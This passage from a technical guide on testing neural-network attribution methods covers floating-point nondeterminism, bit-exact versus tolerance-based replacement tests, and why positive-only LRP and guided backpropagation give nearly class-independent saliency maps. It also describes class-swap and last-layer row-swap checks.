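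The order also depends on the kernel, the small program that carries out an operation on the GPU. Libraries hold several kernels for the same operation and often time them to find the fastest, so the choice can change when the machine is busy. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the same automatic search twice on one device, and its choice changed for one of nine matrix shapes.

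Batch size can also change the output bits. PyTorch doesn't guarantee that an input processed in a batch produces the same bits as the same input processed alone. Occlusion, RISE and integrated gradients all run many altered copies of an input through the network, usually in batches. If a tester computes the map for "cat" in batches of 64 and the map for "dog" in batches of 32, the maps may differ for that reason alone.

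Moving to a different GPU changes more. Cooper and colleagues ran seven matrix multiplications on three types of NVIDIA GPU. With the standard kernels, none of the seven gave the same bits on all three. When two GPUs gave different results, 88% to 99% of the output numbers differed, though by at most five millionths of the output's scale. With kernels whose order of addition depended only on the shape of the matrices, all seven gave the same bits on all three GPUs.

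A less obvious problem is TensorFloat-32, a reduced-precision mode in which newer NVIDIA GPUs use only the first 10 bits of each input's fraction. PyTorch enables it by default for convolutions but not for matrix multiplications, so replacing a convolution with the equivalent matrix multiplication may also change the precision.

### Determinism, reproducibility and the same arithmetic

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism from bitwise reproducibility, which people often confuse. A computation is deterministic if it returns the same result every time on the same machine with the same software. It is bitwise reproducible if it also returns the same bits on different hardware, such as a CPU and a GPU. Bitwise reproducibility is much harder because machines differ in more than the order in which they add numbers. Some calculate $a\times b+c$ in one step and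 round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Some replace extremely small numbers with zero. Different platforms can also produce different random numbers from the same seed, the number used to start a random generator.

Donaghy and colleagues fixed all of these choices and trained a language model whose individual training steps anyone can repeat, bit for bit, on several kinds of hardware. Fixing them usually reduces speed. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a loss of about 20% in matrix-multiplication throughput for one set of fixed-order kernels.

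Most replacement tests need only determinism, since the tester can perform both runs on the same machine. Reproducibility matters when someone else wants to confirm the published bits on another machine.

Determinism alone doesn't justify demanding equal bits after a replacement. Networks $A$ and $B$ are both deterministic, yet their outputs at $(0.1,0.2)$ differ in the last digits on every run. The demand is safe when the two runs perform the same operations on the same numbers in the same order, or when nothing in either run needs rounding. A tester can arrange the second case with a small network that has whole-number weights and inputs. Single precision holds every whole number up to 16,777,216 exactly, so sums that stay below that limit give the same result in any order.

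*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) gives a good example of the first case, though it uses a random forest, not a neural network. The model predicts from census data whether a person earns more than \$50,000. Patel froze the model and added a step before it that replaces a person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band. KernelSHAP builds its altered inputs by mixing values from the person being explained with values from other people in the data. Coarsening the ages before or after mixing gives exactly the same inputs, so the two differently written calculations should return the same scores. On 12 people under two conditions, the largest difference was exactly 0. This argument doesn't apply to LIME, which draws new ages around the original one instead of copying existing ones. Its coefficients differed by up to 0.016.

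### Inequality from the attribution method itself

Some attribution methods would give different maps from run to run even with exact arithmetic. RISE, LIME, KernelSHAP and SmoothGrad draw random numbers, so two runs with different seeds give different scores. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models, doesn't sample masks. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) ran it ten times on the same input and found a variance of zero. KernelSHAP's variance was 0.007.

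The differences can be large enough to matter to people. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a credit applicant whom a classifier rejects with high confidence. One run of SHAP lists the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three factors. Another run on the same model and applicant lists savings, checking account status and credit history.

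Fixing the seed makes such a method repeatable but no more accurate, because every run repeats the same sampling error. Fixing the seed can also fail silently, as it did in the setting Hwang and colleagues used, where the seed that should have controlled KernelSHAP's masks had no effect.

Integrated gradients has a different problem, because software only approximates its integral. In 2019, Sotoudeh and Thakur, in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured the resulting error by computing the integral exactly. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so they found the points where the straight path from the baseline to the input crosses from one linear piece to the next. The gradient is constant between these points, so one gradient per piece is enough to compute the integral exactly.

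When the number of steps was chosen with the usual completeness check, the mean relative error of the scores on three image classifiers was about 24%, 25% and 45%. Getting consistently within 5% of the exact scores took an average of 137, 150 and 269 steps, excluding images that needed more than 1,000. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each step, needed 92, 92 and 223.

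The usual check missed these errors because it looks only at the total. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap in completeness equals the error in the integral of the summed gradient. Errors in individual scores can cancel out in that sum. Take the function

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-\tfrac12)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-\tfrac12)$$

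at $(1,1)$ with a baseline of zero. The exact scores are $(0.5,-0.5)$. Five steps, with the gradient taken at the end of each, give $(0.6,-0.6)$. Both maps sum to 0, which is exactly the change in output, yet each computed score is off by 20%.

More recent work suggests that the error depends heavily on the model. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) integrated the contributions of paths through an image classifier and found the error negligible at 64 steps. For language models, *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) settled on 500 steps for three models and 1,000 for Qwen. So the 2019 figures don't describe integrated gradients in general, but they are a good reason to check the error. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather predictions, measures the completeness gap and also correlates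 the map from $m$ steps with the map from $2m$. This second check is sensible, but it is better to look at the difference between the maps as well, because correlation can miss an error in scale. In the example above, the wrong map $(0.6,-0.6)$ has a correlation of 1 with the exact map $(0.5,-0.5)$ that ten steps give.

### The test, step by step

A bit-exact replacement test changes one thing, derives from theory whether the output or the attribution map should stay the same, and compares the stored bits before and after. The phrase is a description and not the name of an established test. The procedure has four steps:

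1. Fix the seeds and kernels. In PyTorch this means setting the random seed before each run, turning off the timing contest between convolution kernels and switching on deterministic algorithms. The last setting should stop the program with an error when no deterministic version exists. If it only warns, the fused attention routines carry on with their non-deterministic code. The batch size and the hardware also have to stay the same.
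2. Repeat the unchanged run. Any difference between the repeats is the noise floor, the amount of change that occurs when the tester has replaced nothing.
3. Replace one thing, and check that nothing else has changed.
4. Compare the bits first, then the largest difference between corresponding scores, and then the rank correlation, which measures how far the two maps put the input parts in the same order.

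Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, show what the second step adds. They fixed the prompt and any random seed, generated images from text both alone and in batches, and repeated both kinds of run. In one experiment with 100 prompts, every repeat matched its original exactly, but no image from a batch matched the one generated alone. The structural similarity between batched and single images averaged about 0.6, where 1 means identical. Since the noise floor was zero, the batching must have caused the difference.

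Methods that sample can give different scores when rerun with a new seed, even if nothing else changes. Patel measured this variation as a floor before testing how using coarser ages changed the score for age. KernelSHAP's score changed by more than the floor in all six conditions, but LIME's did so in only two. This comparison is somewhat conservative because the original and changed runs shared a seed, which cancels part of the sampling noise, while the floor came from pairs of runs with different seeds. A change below the floor could therefore still be real.

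The third step is easy to get wrong. Cooper and colleagues found that one language model's template inserts the current date into every prompt, so tests that ran past midnight compared different inputs, and the results looked like a hardware problem. To detect accidental changes to the model, Patel computed a hash, a short fingerprint, of every tree in the forest before and after the explanations.

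The usual equality operator is unreliable for comparing bits in the fourth step. It treats 0 and −0 as equal although their bits differ, and it treats "not a number", the marker for an undefined result, as unequal to itself. Comparing the raw bytes avoids both problems, and a tester can then choose to ignore differences in the sign of zero.

The other two measures are included because any single score can hide a failure. In Patel's experiment, the median rank correlation stayed above 0.979 and the top three features typically did not change. Yet for between 45% and 94% of the people, KernelSHAP's score for age changed much more than it usually would from repetition alone, while their predicted class stayed the same. Patel ranked the features by absolute value, a common choice that also ignores signs, so the maps $(6,-1)$ and $(6,1)$ would agree perfectly.

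Hwang and colleagues found the opposite failure, in which the distance between two maps was often small even though the most important feature had changed. This can happen whenever the leading scores are close together. Counting the numbers that differ is also unreliable by itself. Cooper and colleagues found that up to 99% of the numbers differed between GPUs, all by negligible amounts, whereas a bug that wipes out one patch of a heatmap changes only a few numbers, but by large amounts.

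### Equality can be a pass or a failure

Whether equal bits are good news depends on what the tester replaced.

| What the tester replaces | What theory predicts | If the result is equal | If it differs by more than noise and rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target class, where the classes use the input differently | the map changes | failure: the method is class-blind | the map depends on the class, but may still be wrong |
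| A layer's type, with the same arithmetic | the output and map stay equal, bit for bit | pass | failure: if only the map differs, the method depends on the layer type |
| The whole network, by one that computes the same function | the output stays equal up to rounding, and on the functional view so does the map | pass | failure on the functional view, if the outputs agree |
| Trained weights, by random ones | the output and map change | failure: the map ignores those weights | the map depends on the weights, but may still be wrong |
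| An input part that supposedly has no effect | the output stays equal | pass for this replacement | failure: the part has an effect |
| An input part that supposedly has an effect | the output changes by the predicted amount | failure | pass only if the size and sign match the prediction |

Attention rollout, for example, fails the target-class test because its maps for "cat" and "dog" are bit-for-bit identical.

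Noise makes a good method look bad when theory predicts equality, but it can also make a bad method look good when theory predicts a change. Suppose someone averages rollout over noisy copies of an image and draws fresh noise for each class. The maps for "cat" and "dog" will differ, even though the method uses no information about the class. If the tester uses the same seed for both runs and the set-up is deterministic, the maps will be identical, which reveals that the method ignores the class. Bit-exact comparison is most useful in this situation because it replaces a statistical question with a yes-or-no check.

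### When "effectively identical" is the better demand

A replacement test can't reasonably demand bit-exact equality when the replacement changes the arithmetic, as happens with a different GPU, another batch size, lower numerical precision, and most pairs of networks that compute the same function. It is better to require that the results differ by less than a tolerance the tester chose before the run. The loss in quality is often small. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) recomputed the maps of image classifiers in half precision, which stores numbers in 16 bits. The average quality of the maps changed by just over 0.01%, and 98% of the results stayed within 5% of the quality of their reference maps.

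Small numerical differences do more harm in systems that use their own output as input. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from 2025, reports that the accuracy of one reasoning model varied by up to 9% with the number and type of GPUs and the batch size. An early rounding difference can change one word, and every later word depends on it. A classifier produces its logits in a single pass, so errors have less chance to build up, but they can still change the predicted class when two classes are nearly tied.

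The tolerance has to apply to the quantity being tested. Equal accuracy is little evidence that two models have the same attribution maps. In Patel's experiment, representing age more coarsely changed KernelSHAP's scores for age a great deal, although it changed the predicted class of at most 5.8% of the people and barely affected the model's overall performance.

Choosing the size of the tolerance is harder. Shanmugavelu and colleagues mention a physics program with some tests that allow errors of only $10^{-14}$, but shuffling a million numbers changed their sum by up to about $4\times10^{-13}$. A tolerance that tight can reject correct code, while a loose one can hide a bug. Repeating both runs in double precision helps distinguish rounding differences from real disagreements. Rounding differences should shrink by roughly nine orders of magnitude, since double precision keeps about nine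 more decimal digits, while a real disagreement stays the same size. In double precision, the outputs of $A$ and $B$ move closer together, but their LRP maps from the previous section remain just as far apart.

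## Replacing the target class

The simplest replacement test keeps the network and input fixed and changes only the target class. A tester computes one attribution map for "cat" and another for "dog", then compares them. If the network uses the input differently for the two classes, a faithful method must return different maps.

The two maps can be identical in every bit, nearly identical, or clearly different. A bit-exact comparison picks out only the identical ones. Nearly identical maps cause most of the trouble, because a computer can detect their differences but nobody could see them in a heatmap.

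### Identical maps

Attention rollout never uses the target class, so in the earlier example with two image patches it would give the scores 0.25 and 0.15 for every class.

Multiplying the rollout scores by the probability of the target class, so that unlikely classes look fainter, can hide this problem. With probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, the maps become about $(0.18,0.11)$ and $(0.07,0.04)$, and a bit-exact comparison no longer detects the problem. But software usually rescales a map before drawing it, so the two heatmaps would still look the same. A tester should therefore also divide each map by its largest absolute value and compare again, with a small tolerance because division introduces rounding error.

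Identical maps for different target classes can have causes other than a class-blind method. The program may ignore the requested class and always explain the predicted one. Running the plain gradient through the same code would reveal this. Grad-CAM also sets negative values to zero in its last step, so two classes with no positive evidence in the picture can both get blank maps. Comparing the maps before that step avoids this problem.

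### How positive-only rules lose the class

Several LRP rules do use the target class, but their maps hardly depend on it. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) used VGG-16, an image network with 16 layers of weights, to test the LRP rule that counts only positive contributions. They computed maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture and scaled both maps to the range 0 to 1. The L1 norm of the difference between the maps (the sum of the absolute differences) was 0.000371.

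The cause lies in how the rule passes relevance down. At each layer it multiplies the relevance by a matrix whose entries are shares of positive input, so no entry is negative. The whole backward pass is a product of such matrices,

$$R=A_1A_2\cdots A_n\,v_c$$

where $A_1$ belongs to the layer nearest the input. The starting vector $v_c$ has a single non-zero entry, at the target class, and $A_n$ acts on it first. The target class enters nowhere else.

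To see what repeated multiplication does, let every layer have the same matrix,

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

and start from $(1,0)$ for class 1 and $(0,1)$ for class 2:

| Layers | Map for class 1 | Map for class 2 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.8 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 10 | (29525, 29524) | (29524, 29525) | 0.9999999994 |
| 16, in single precision | (21523360, 21523360) | (21523360, 21523360) | 1 |

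The starting vector $(1,0)$ is half of $(1,1)$ plus half of $(1,-1)$, and $(0,1)$ is half of $(1,1)$ minus half of $(1,-1)$. Each layer triples the part that the classes share, $(1,1)$, and leaves the part that distinguishes them, $(1,-1)$, unchanged. The two scores in a map therefore keep growing but still differ by 1. LRP also rescales at each layer to keep the total relevance constant, which here means dividing by 3. In exact arithmetic this doesn't change the proportions, and after ten layers one input has 50.0008% of the relevance and the other has 49.9992%.

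At layer 16, rounding makes the two maps identical in single precision. The exact maps are $(21523361, 21523360)$ and its reverse, but single precision can't store odd numbers above 16,777,216, so it rounds 21523361 to 21523360. In double precision the maps would still differ. Whether the same method produces bit-identical maps therefore depends on the network's depth and the number format. The ten-layer maps fail the bit-exactness test even though nobody could tell their heatmaps apart, so failing it doesn't show that a method makes any meaningful use of the class.

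Real networks have a different matrix in every layer. Sixt and colleagues prove a theorem for that case. Take an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit, and suppose that the limit has no zero column and no two columns at right angles. The product then converges to a matrix of rank 1, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single vector:

$$A_1A_2A_3\cdots=c\,\gamma^\top$$

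Applied to any starting vector $v$, this matrix gives $(\gamma^\top v)\,c$. The target class affects only the number $\gamma^\top v$, so changing it can rescale the whole map but can't change its pattern. Geometrically, the proof relies on the cone spanned by the columns of a non-negative matrix. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces these columns with non-negative combinations of themselves, which stay inside the cone. Under the theorem's conditions, the cone keeps narrowing until only one direction is left.

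Convolutions slow the convergence of relevance. A filter that covers a single position doesn't mix positions, so relevance converges separately at each one. Larger filters overlap and spread the convergence across the image.

Negative entries can prevent it. If one sign in the example changes, so that the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

then after ten layers the maps are $(-237,3116)$ and $(-3116,-237)$, which are at right angles, as the starting vectors were. But negative entries are no guarantee. With $-1$ in both off-diagonal places, the ten-layer maps are $(29525,-29524)$ and $(-29524,29525)$, almost exact negatives of each other, so the class affects little beyond the overall sign.

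### Convergence in trained networks

Real networks have finitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how closely the results converge in them. They replaced the relevance at the last layer with random vectors, sent these back through trained networks, and computed the cosine similarity of the results at every layer. Besides LRP, they tested deconvolution, guided backpropagation and several other methods that change the backward pass. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for nearly all of them. For the positive-only LRP rule, the median was above 0.999999 even on a six-layer network.

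LRP variants that give negative contributions some weight did only slightly better. The usual setting, which weights positive contributions by 2 and negative ones by 1, still converged. Weights of 5 and 4 reduced the convergence on VGG-16, but much less on the deeper ResNet-50. High enough weights stop the convergence but make the maps noisy.

The basic LRP rule didn't converge. In ReLU networks it is equivalent to gradient times input, and the gradient's matrices have both positive and negative entries. The other exception was DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value for a reference input and propagates positive and negative contributions back separately. At each linear layer, negative weights turn some positive relevance negative and some negative relevance positive. Sixt and colleagues removed this sign change, and DeepLIFT then converged like the rest. This is good evidence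 for their explanation because they changed only the suspected cause.

Two popular repairs don't remove the cause. One uses the basic rule in the final fully connected layers and a convergent rule in the convolutional layers below. On VGG-16, changing the target class could then change how bright each region was, but not which details stood out within it. On ResNet-50, even the brightness of the regions converged, because the last convolutional layers have only 7 by 7 positions and their filters soon mix all of them.

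The other repair, contrastive LRP, subtracts a map for the remaining classes from the map for the target class. In the ten-layer example, this leaves $(1,-1)$, which does depend on the class. At layer 16 in single precision, it leaves $(0,0)$ because rounding has already erased the difference between the two maps.

### Guided backpropagation and the alignment account

The rank-1 theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, because that method's backward pass drops negative signals at every ReLU and so isn't multiplication by a fixed matrix. Sixt and colleagues attribute guided backpropagation's failure to a different mechanism, citing a 2018 analysis by Nie and colleagues which found that the method tends to reconstruct the input.

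Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, find separate explanations of guided backpropagation and LRP unsatisfying because the two methods produce very similar maps, and they propose a single explanation. A neuron is active only if its weight vector points to the same side as its input. The gradient sums the weight vectors of the active neurons with positive and negative signs. Guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP discard the negative terms, leaving a sum of vectors that all point roughly the same way as the input. The components perpendicular to the input tend to cancel, so the map resembles the input.

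A small network illustrates this. The input is $(1,0)$, and four hidden neurons have input weights $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$, so all four have activation 1. The output weights are $(3,3,-1,-2)$ for class 1 and $(-2,-1,3,3)$ for class 2, so both logits are 3.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 2) | (3, −1) |
| Guided backpropagation | 3(1, 1) + 3(1, −1) = (6, 0) | 3(1, 2) + 3(1, −2) = (6, 0) |

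Increasing the second input raises the class 1 score and lowers the class 2 score, and the positive evidence for the two classes comes from different neurons. Guided backpropagation still gives both classes the same map, which is exactly parallel to the input. The components in other directions cancel exactly because the weights are symmetrical about the input. In trained networks they cancel only approximately, so the maps are nearly identical rather than bit-identical.

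Zheng and colleagues prove an approximate version for a network with one hidden layer and random weights distributed equally in all directions. With enough neurons, the map is close to a scaled copy of the input.

For LRP, the two accounts are partly compatible, since convergence explains why all classes receive the same map, while alignment explains why that map resembles the picture. They differ more clearly on shallow networks, because convergence to rank 1 takes many layers, but the four-neuron network loses the class after one. Zheng and colleagues report that their predictions fitted their experiments better than those of the earlier theories. But their theorem covers only random weights and one hidden layer, so their account of trained deep networks depends on experiments. For positive-only LRP, the rank-1 account has firmer support, because it combines a theorem with direct measurements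 in trained networks. Explaining guided backpropagation requires something like the alignment account.

Zheng and colleagues also view these maps more favourably, as representing the input information that the network used in its decision. That may be true of the decision as a whole, but a map that is the same for "cat" and "dog" can't show which of that information counted towards either class.

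### How much maps change in practice

A tester who can't use bit-exactness as the criterion has to choose a similarity measure, a second class and a set of images, and each choice affects the result.

Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class on 200 images, using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. The methods that converge scored very close to 1. The class-sensitive methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8, so even their maps were fairly similar. Both maps come from the same image, and its strong edges may appear in each.

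They also suggest that people missed the problem earlier because most pictures in the standard image collections show only one kind of object, so a map that highlights that object looks right for whichever class one asks about. Pictures with both a cat and a dog are much better tests.

In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) computed the rank correlation between attribution maps for VGG-16's most and least likely classes on 1,000 images, one from each ImageNet class. The correlation was close to 1 at every layer for guided backpropagation and for excitation backpropagation, which uses the same positive-only rule as LRP. Contrastive excitation backpropagation, which adds negative weights at the last layer, came closest to 0. Grad-CAM and some other methods that sum contributions over feature maps had negative correlations.

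Rebuffi and colleagues treat a correlation of 0 as ideal, because the least likely class isn't in the picture and its map should be uninformative. This is debatable, since a negative correlation can be correct for signed maps. If a dog's face is strong evidence for "corgi" and against "black widow spider", a faithful signed map should give it opposite signs for the two classes.

They also found that Grad-CAM gave meaningful maps only at the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM gives each feature map only one weight, so all information about location comes from the feature maps, which in earlier layers respond to dogs and cats alike.

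As a remedy, they propose changing the network slightly before computing each map, by taking one training step towards the class being explained. This weakened the correlation between the two maps for nearly every method. However, the step gives each class its own set of weights, so the two maps no longer explain the same network. Even attention rollout would return different maps after this step, because the attention weights would change.

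Distances between maps can also mislead. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) reports the average distance between maps for two fixed classes over 1,000 images on VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation maps barely changed between classes. Deep Taylor decomposition, another method that uses the positive-only rule, had a noticeably larger average distance. On individual images, however, its two maps were either almost the same or one was entirely zero, which happened when that class had a negative logit. Changing the class could therefore blank the map but barely altered it otherwise. Normalising each map and treating blank ones separately would have shown this.

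The choice of the second class matters most in Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*. They explain video classifiers that read a clip token by token and keep a running summary, or state. Their method, READ, splits the final state into contributions from each token. They compare it with Layer-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, with MambaLRP, a version of LRP for this kind of network, and with integrated gradients. As controls they use two fixed maps, one centred on the frame and one random, which depend on neither the network nor the class. For a mid-sized network on a collection of clips of people handling objects, the correlations with the map for the predicted class were as follows:

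| Method | Map for the runner-up class | Map for a random class |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed centre map | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fixed random map | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| MambaLRP | 0.70 | −0.09 |
| READ | 0.45 | −0.03 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.32 | not reported |

Replacing the target class with a random one completely separates MambaLRP from Layer-CAM, whose maps stay the same even when the new class has nothing to do with the clip. When the runner-up is used instead, MambaLRP looks as insensitive to the class as Layer-CAM, probably because the runner-up is often a similar action that depends on the same hands and objects, so MambaLRP's maps for the two classes should overlap.

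The controls also show that sensitivity to the class isn't enough to establish that a method is faithful. The random control scores 1.00 only because it uses the same random map for every class. If it drew a new one each time, its correlation would be about 0, which would count as excellent on this test. Sensitivity isn't enough for real methods either. Integrated gradients had the lowest correlation with the runner-up on these clips, but when Trędowicz and colleagues removed and restored the regions each method ranked highest, it did worst of the four and MambaLRP did best.

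Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, ask a narrower question about Grad-CAM and its relatives. They take the 5% of pixels with the highest scores in the map for the predicted class, do the same for the runner-up, and compute what fraction the two sets share. For each method and network, they then run a significance test on pictures that the network classified correctly. A method passes if its median overlap is significantly below 50%. They also introduce a method of their own, called CASE like the paper. The results on networks trained on ImageNet were:

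| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| AblationCAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| LayerCAM | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| ScoreCAM | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| CASE | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Every method passes on DenseNet. Williamson and colleagues attribute this to its last convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 feature maps are active for a typical class. When they used the normalisation layer that follows it, only CASE and ScoreCAM still passed. None of these methods should therefore be called class-blind in general, since the result can change with the layer.

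The sparsity explanation is less convincing. In this version of DenseNet, the last convolution produces only 32 of the 1,920 feature maps that the classifier takes as input, and the rest come from earlier layers. Fewer than 20 active maps out of 32 isn't especially sparse, and a heatmap from that layer omits most of the classifier's input. Such a heatmap may distinguish the classes well but still explain the logit poorly.

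A fail in this table means only that the test found no convincing evidence of a median overlap below 50%, so a method can fail even when its maps are far from identical. Many of these networks end in a 7 by 7 grid, where 5% of the area is about two and a half cells, so a small shift of the peak can change the overlap a lot. The runner-up is also usually similar to the predicted class. The paper's examples include a green lizard and an American chameleon, and a valley and a cliff.

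### When similar maps are correct

Two classes may depend on the same evidence. In the extreme case, the logit of class 2 is always the logit of class 1 minus 3. If there are no other classes, the probabilities are about 0.95 and 0.05, but every pixel affects both logits by the same amount, so a faithful gradient map is the same for both. A test that requires the two maps to differ would reject a correct method. ImageNet's separate classes "sunglass" and "sunglasses" come close to this case.

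The tester therefore needs to know beforehand that the network treats the two classes differently. The tester can check this without an attribution map by covering parts of the input and recording both logits. In the linear example, setting the first input to zero lowers the logits by 6 and 2, and setting the second to zero raises one by 1 and lowers the other by 2. Because these effects differ, the maps must differ too. If the two logits always moved together, the pair would be useless for this test.

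Contrastive methods remove evidence that classes share. CASE takes the gradient for the target class and subtracts its component along the average gradient of the classes that the network most often confuses with the target. In the linear example, the gradients for classes 1 and 2 are $(3,-1)$ and $(1,2)$, so the subtraction leaves $(2.8,-1.4)$. Moving the input in this direction raises the logit of class 1 and leaves that of class 2 unchanged. The result is a sensible description of what separates the classes, but not of how the network computed the logit of class 1. The fin may not help to tell a tiger shark from a great white, yet it may still account for much of the score for "tiger shark".

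CASE therefore passes its own class test largely by design, and the test can't show whether CASE has removed too much. Williamson and colleagues also measured how far the network's confidence fell when they removed the highest-scoring pixels. On VGG, confidence fell by 0.132 for CASE, compared with 0.154 for LayerCAM and 0.147 for ScoreCAM, both of which failed the class test on that network. On the other three networks, none of the older methods did significantly better than CASE.

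Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Now you see me!*, try to keep shared evidence where it is informative. Their procedure, VAR, computes maps for a chosen set of classes and applies a softmax across the classes at every pixel. It keeps a pixel for a class only if that class's share exceeds an equal split by at least 0.01, so whether shared evidence is kept depends on which classes are chosen. Suppose "notebook" and "keyboard" both score 1 on a pixel and two other classes score 0. At VAR's settings, "notebook" and "keyboard" each get a share of almost 0.5, well above the equal split of 0.25, so the pixel stays in both maps. If the set contains only "notebook" and "keyboard", each gets exactly the equal split of 0.5, so VAR removes the pixel from both maps.

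Their results also show that guided backpropagation is not strictly class-blind. They arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid and computed attribution maps for a ResNet-50's classification of the object in each. Only 25% of the area that guided backpropagation highlighted lay in the correct quarter, which is what chance would give. After VAR, 83% did. The original maps must have contained class-dependent differences too small for a viewer to see, which VAR amplified. With four classes, a class needs a lead of only about 0.005 over three equal rivals to keep a pixel.

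Classifiers with only two classes create a different difficulty. Their softmax probabilities always sum to 1, so anything that raises one lowers the other by the same amount, and the two gradients are exact negatives:

$$\nabla p_1=-\nabla p_2$$

In the linear example they are about $(0.39,-0.59)$ and $(-0.39,0.59)$. The original gradient method takes absolute values, and both maps become $(0.39,0.59)$. A tester would conclude that the method ignores the class, although only its last step has discarded the difference. (Rounding may also leave the computed maps a bit or two apart.)

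Explaining the logits often helps. Here their gradients are $(3,-1)$ and $(1,2)$, which differ in absolute value. But training pushes two-class networks towards the same problem. Each training step on the usual loss changes the two rows of last-layer weights by exactly opposite amounts, so if both rows start near zero, they end up nearly opposite, and so do the logits. It is safest to compare maps with their signs kept.

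A correlation of $-1$ could come from a two-class network whose classes really are opposites, or from a rank-1 product that has flipped the sign of one fixed map, as in the example with two negative entries. If the network has more than two classes, a third map can show whether the method has converged. Three maps can't all be opposites of one another, so if the method has converged, at least two of them must be nearly identical. If the method uses the class, three unrelated classes should give three different patterns.

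### Swapping two rows of the last layer

A tester can also change the target class in a way that should leave the map exactly as it was. The last layer computes each logit from its own row of weights and its own bias:

$$z_c=w_c\cdot h+b_c$$

where $h$ holds the activations of the layer below. Suppose that the tester swaps the rows and biases of classes 1 and 2 and then asks for class 2. That output now computes what class 1 computed before, so its map should equal the old map for class 1. In the linear example, the swapped network has $z_2=3x_1-x_2$, and gradient times input for class 2 gives $(6,-1)$, as it did for class 1 before the swap. The functional and computational views of faithfulness agree on this prediction, because the swap moves a label and leaves the calculation behind it alone.

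For methods that use only the gradient of a logit, the tester can usually require every bit to match. The backward pass begins with a 1 at the target class and zeros elsewhere. In the last layer, the gradient for each activation is then one weight plus a series of zeros, and adding zero causes no rounding. The layers below therefore receive the same numbers and perform the same operations. Rules that start from the logit's value, such as LRP, also depend on the long sum that produces it. A GPU kernel might process rows differently depending on their position, so the tester should first check that the moved logit has the same bits.

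A bit-exact match can fail with softmax, because softmax adds up the exponentials of all the logits and the swap changes their order. The total may then round differently, so the probabilities and their gradients can differ in the last digits, and the comparison needs a tolerance. With only two classes, the total doesn't change, since $a+b$ and $b+a$ round to the same number. Methods that sample at random also need the same seed in both runs.

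The row swap is useful for finding information that software stores by class number. CASE, for instance, looks up the target's rivals in a table of the network's past confusions, so the tester also has to swap the matching rows and columns of that table. If the program keeps an old copy, it will contrast the class with the wrong rivals and the map will change. The tester also has to update VAR's set of classes to match the swap.

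Attention rollout passes the row-swap test because it ignores the last layer. A program that always explains the predicted class also passes, because the prediction moves with its row. The test must therefore be run alongside the ordinary comparison of two classes. A method that uses the target class correctly gives different maps for classes 1 and 2, and swapping the rows exchanges the two maps.

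Neither comparison can detect a wrong list of class names. Trędowicz and colleagues found this problem in a released video classifier. The usual list of labels is alphabetical, but the classifier's outputs were in a different order. With the alphabetical list, the network ran normally, but its accuracy was no better than chance. Every map would have been computed for the wrong action, and swapping rows would have moved the wrong names consistently. They loaded the order supplied with the weights and checked the accuracy before computing any maps.

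## Replacing layers or networks without changing the output

Swapping two rows of the last layer does not change how each logit is calculated. A tester can also change the calculation while keeping the logits the same, by replacing a layer or the whole network. Many attribution tools rewrite layers in every model they explain, so their users need to check that the rewritten model still gives the original logits. When a tester replaces the whole network with one that gives the same outputs, the test is whether the attribution map also stays the same.

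### Swapping layers to change the backward pass

PyTorch lets a programmer define the forward and backward steps of a layer separately. A tool can therefore keep a layer's forward step and replace its derivative with another rule.

LXT, short for "LRP eXplains Transformers", is a PyTorch library that does this for layer-wise relevance propagation. It implements AttnLRP, a set of LRP rules for transformers that Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024. Its replacements include the following:

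| Operation | Backward rule in LXT |
|---|---|
| Linear layer | the ε-rule |
| Addition of two arrays | the ε-rule, in proportion to the two terms |
| Multiplication, number by number | half of the relevance to each factor |
| Matrix multiplication | the ε-rule across each sum, then half to each factor |
| Softmax | a first-order Taylor approximation |
| Root-mean-square normalisation | relevance passes through unchanged |

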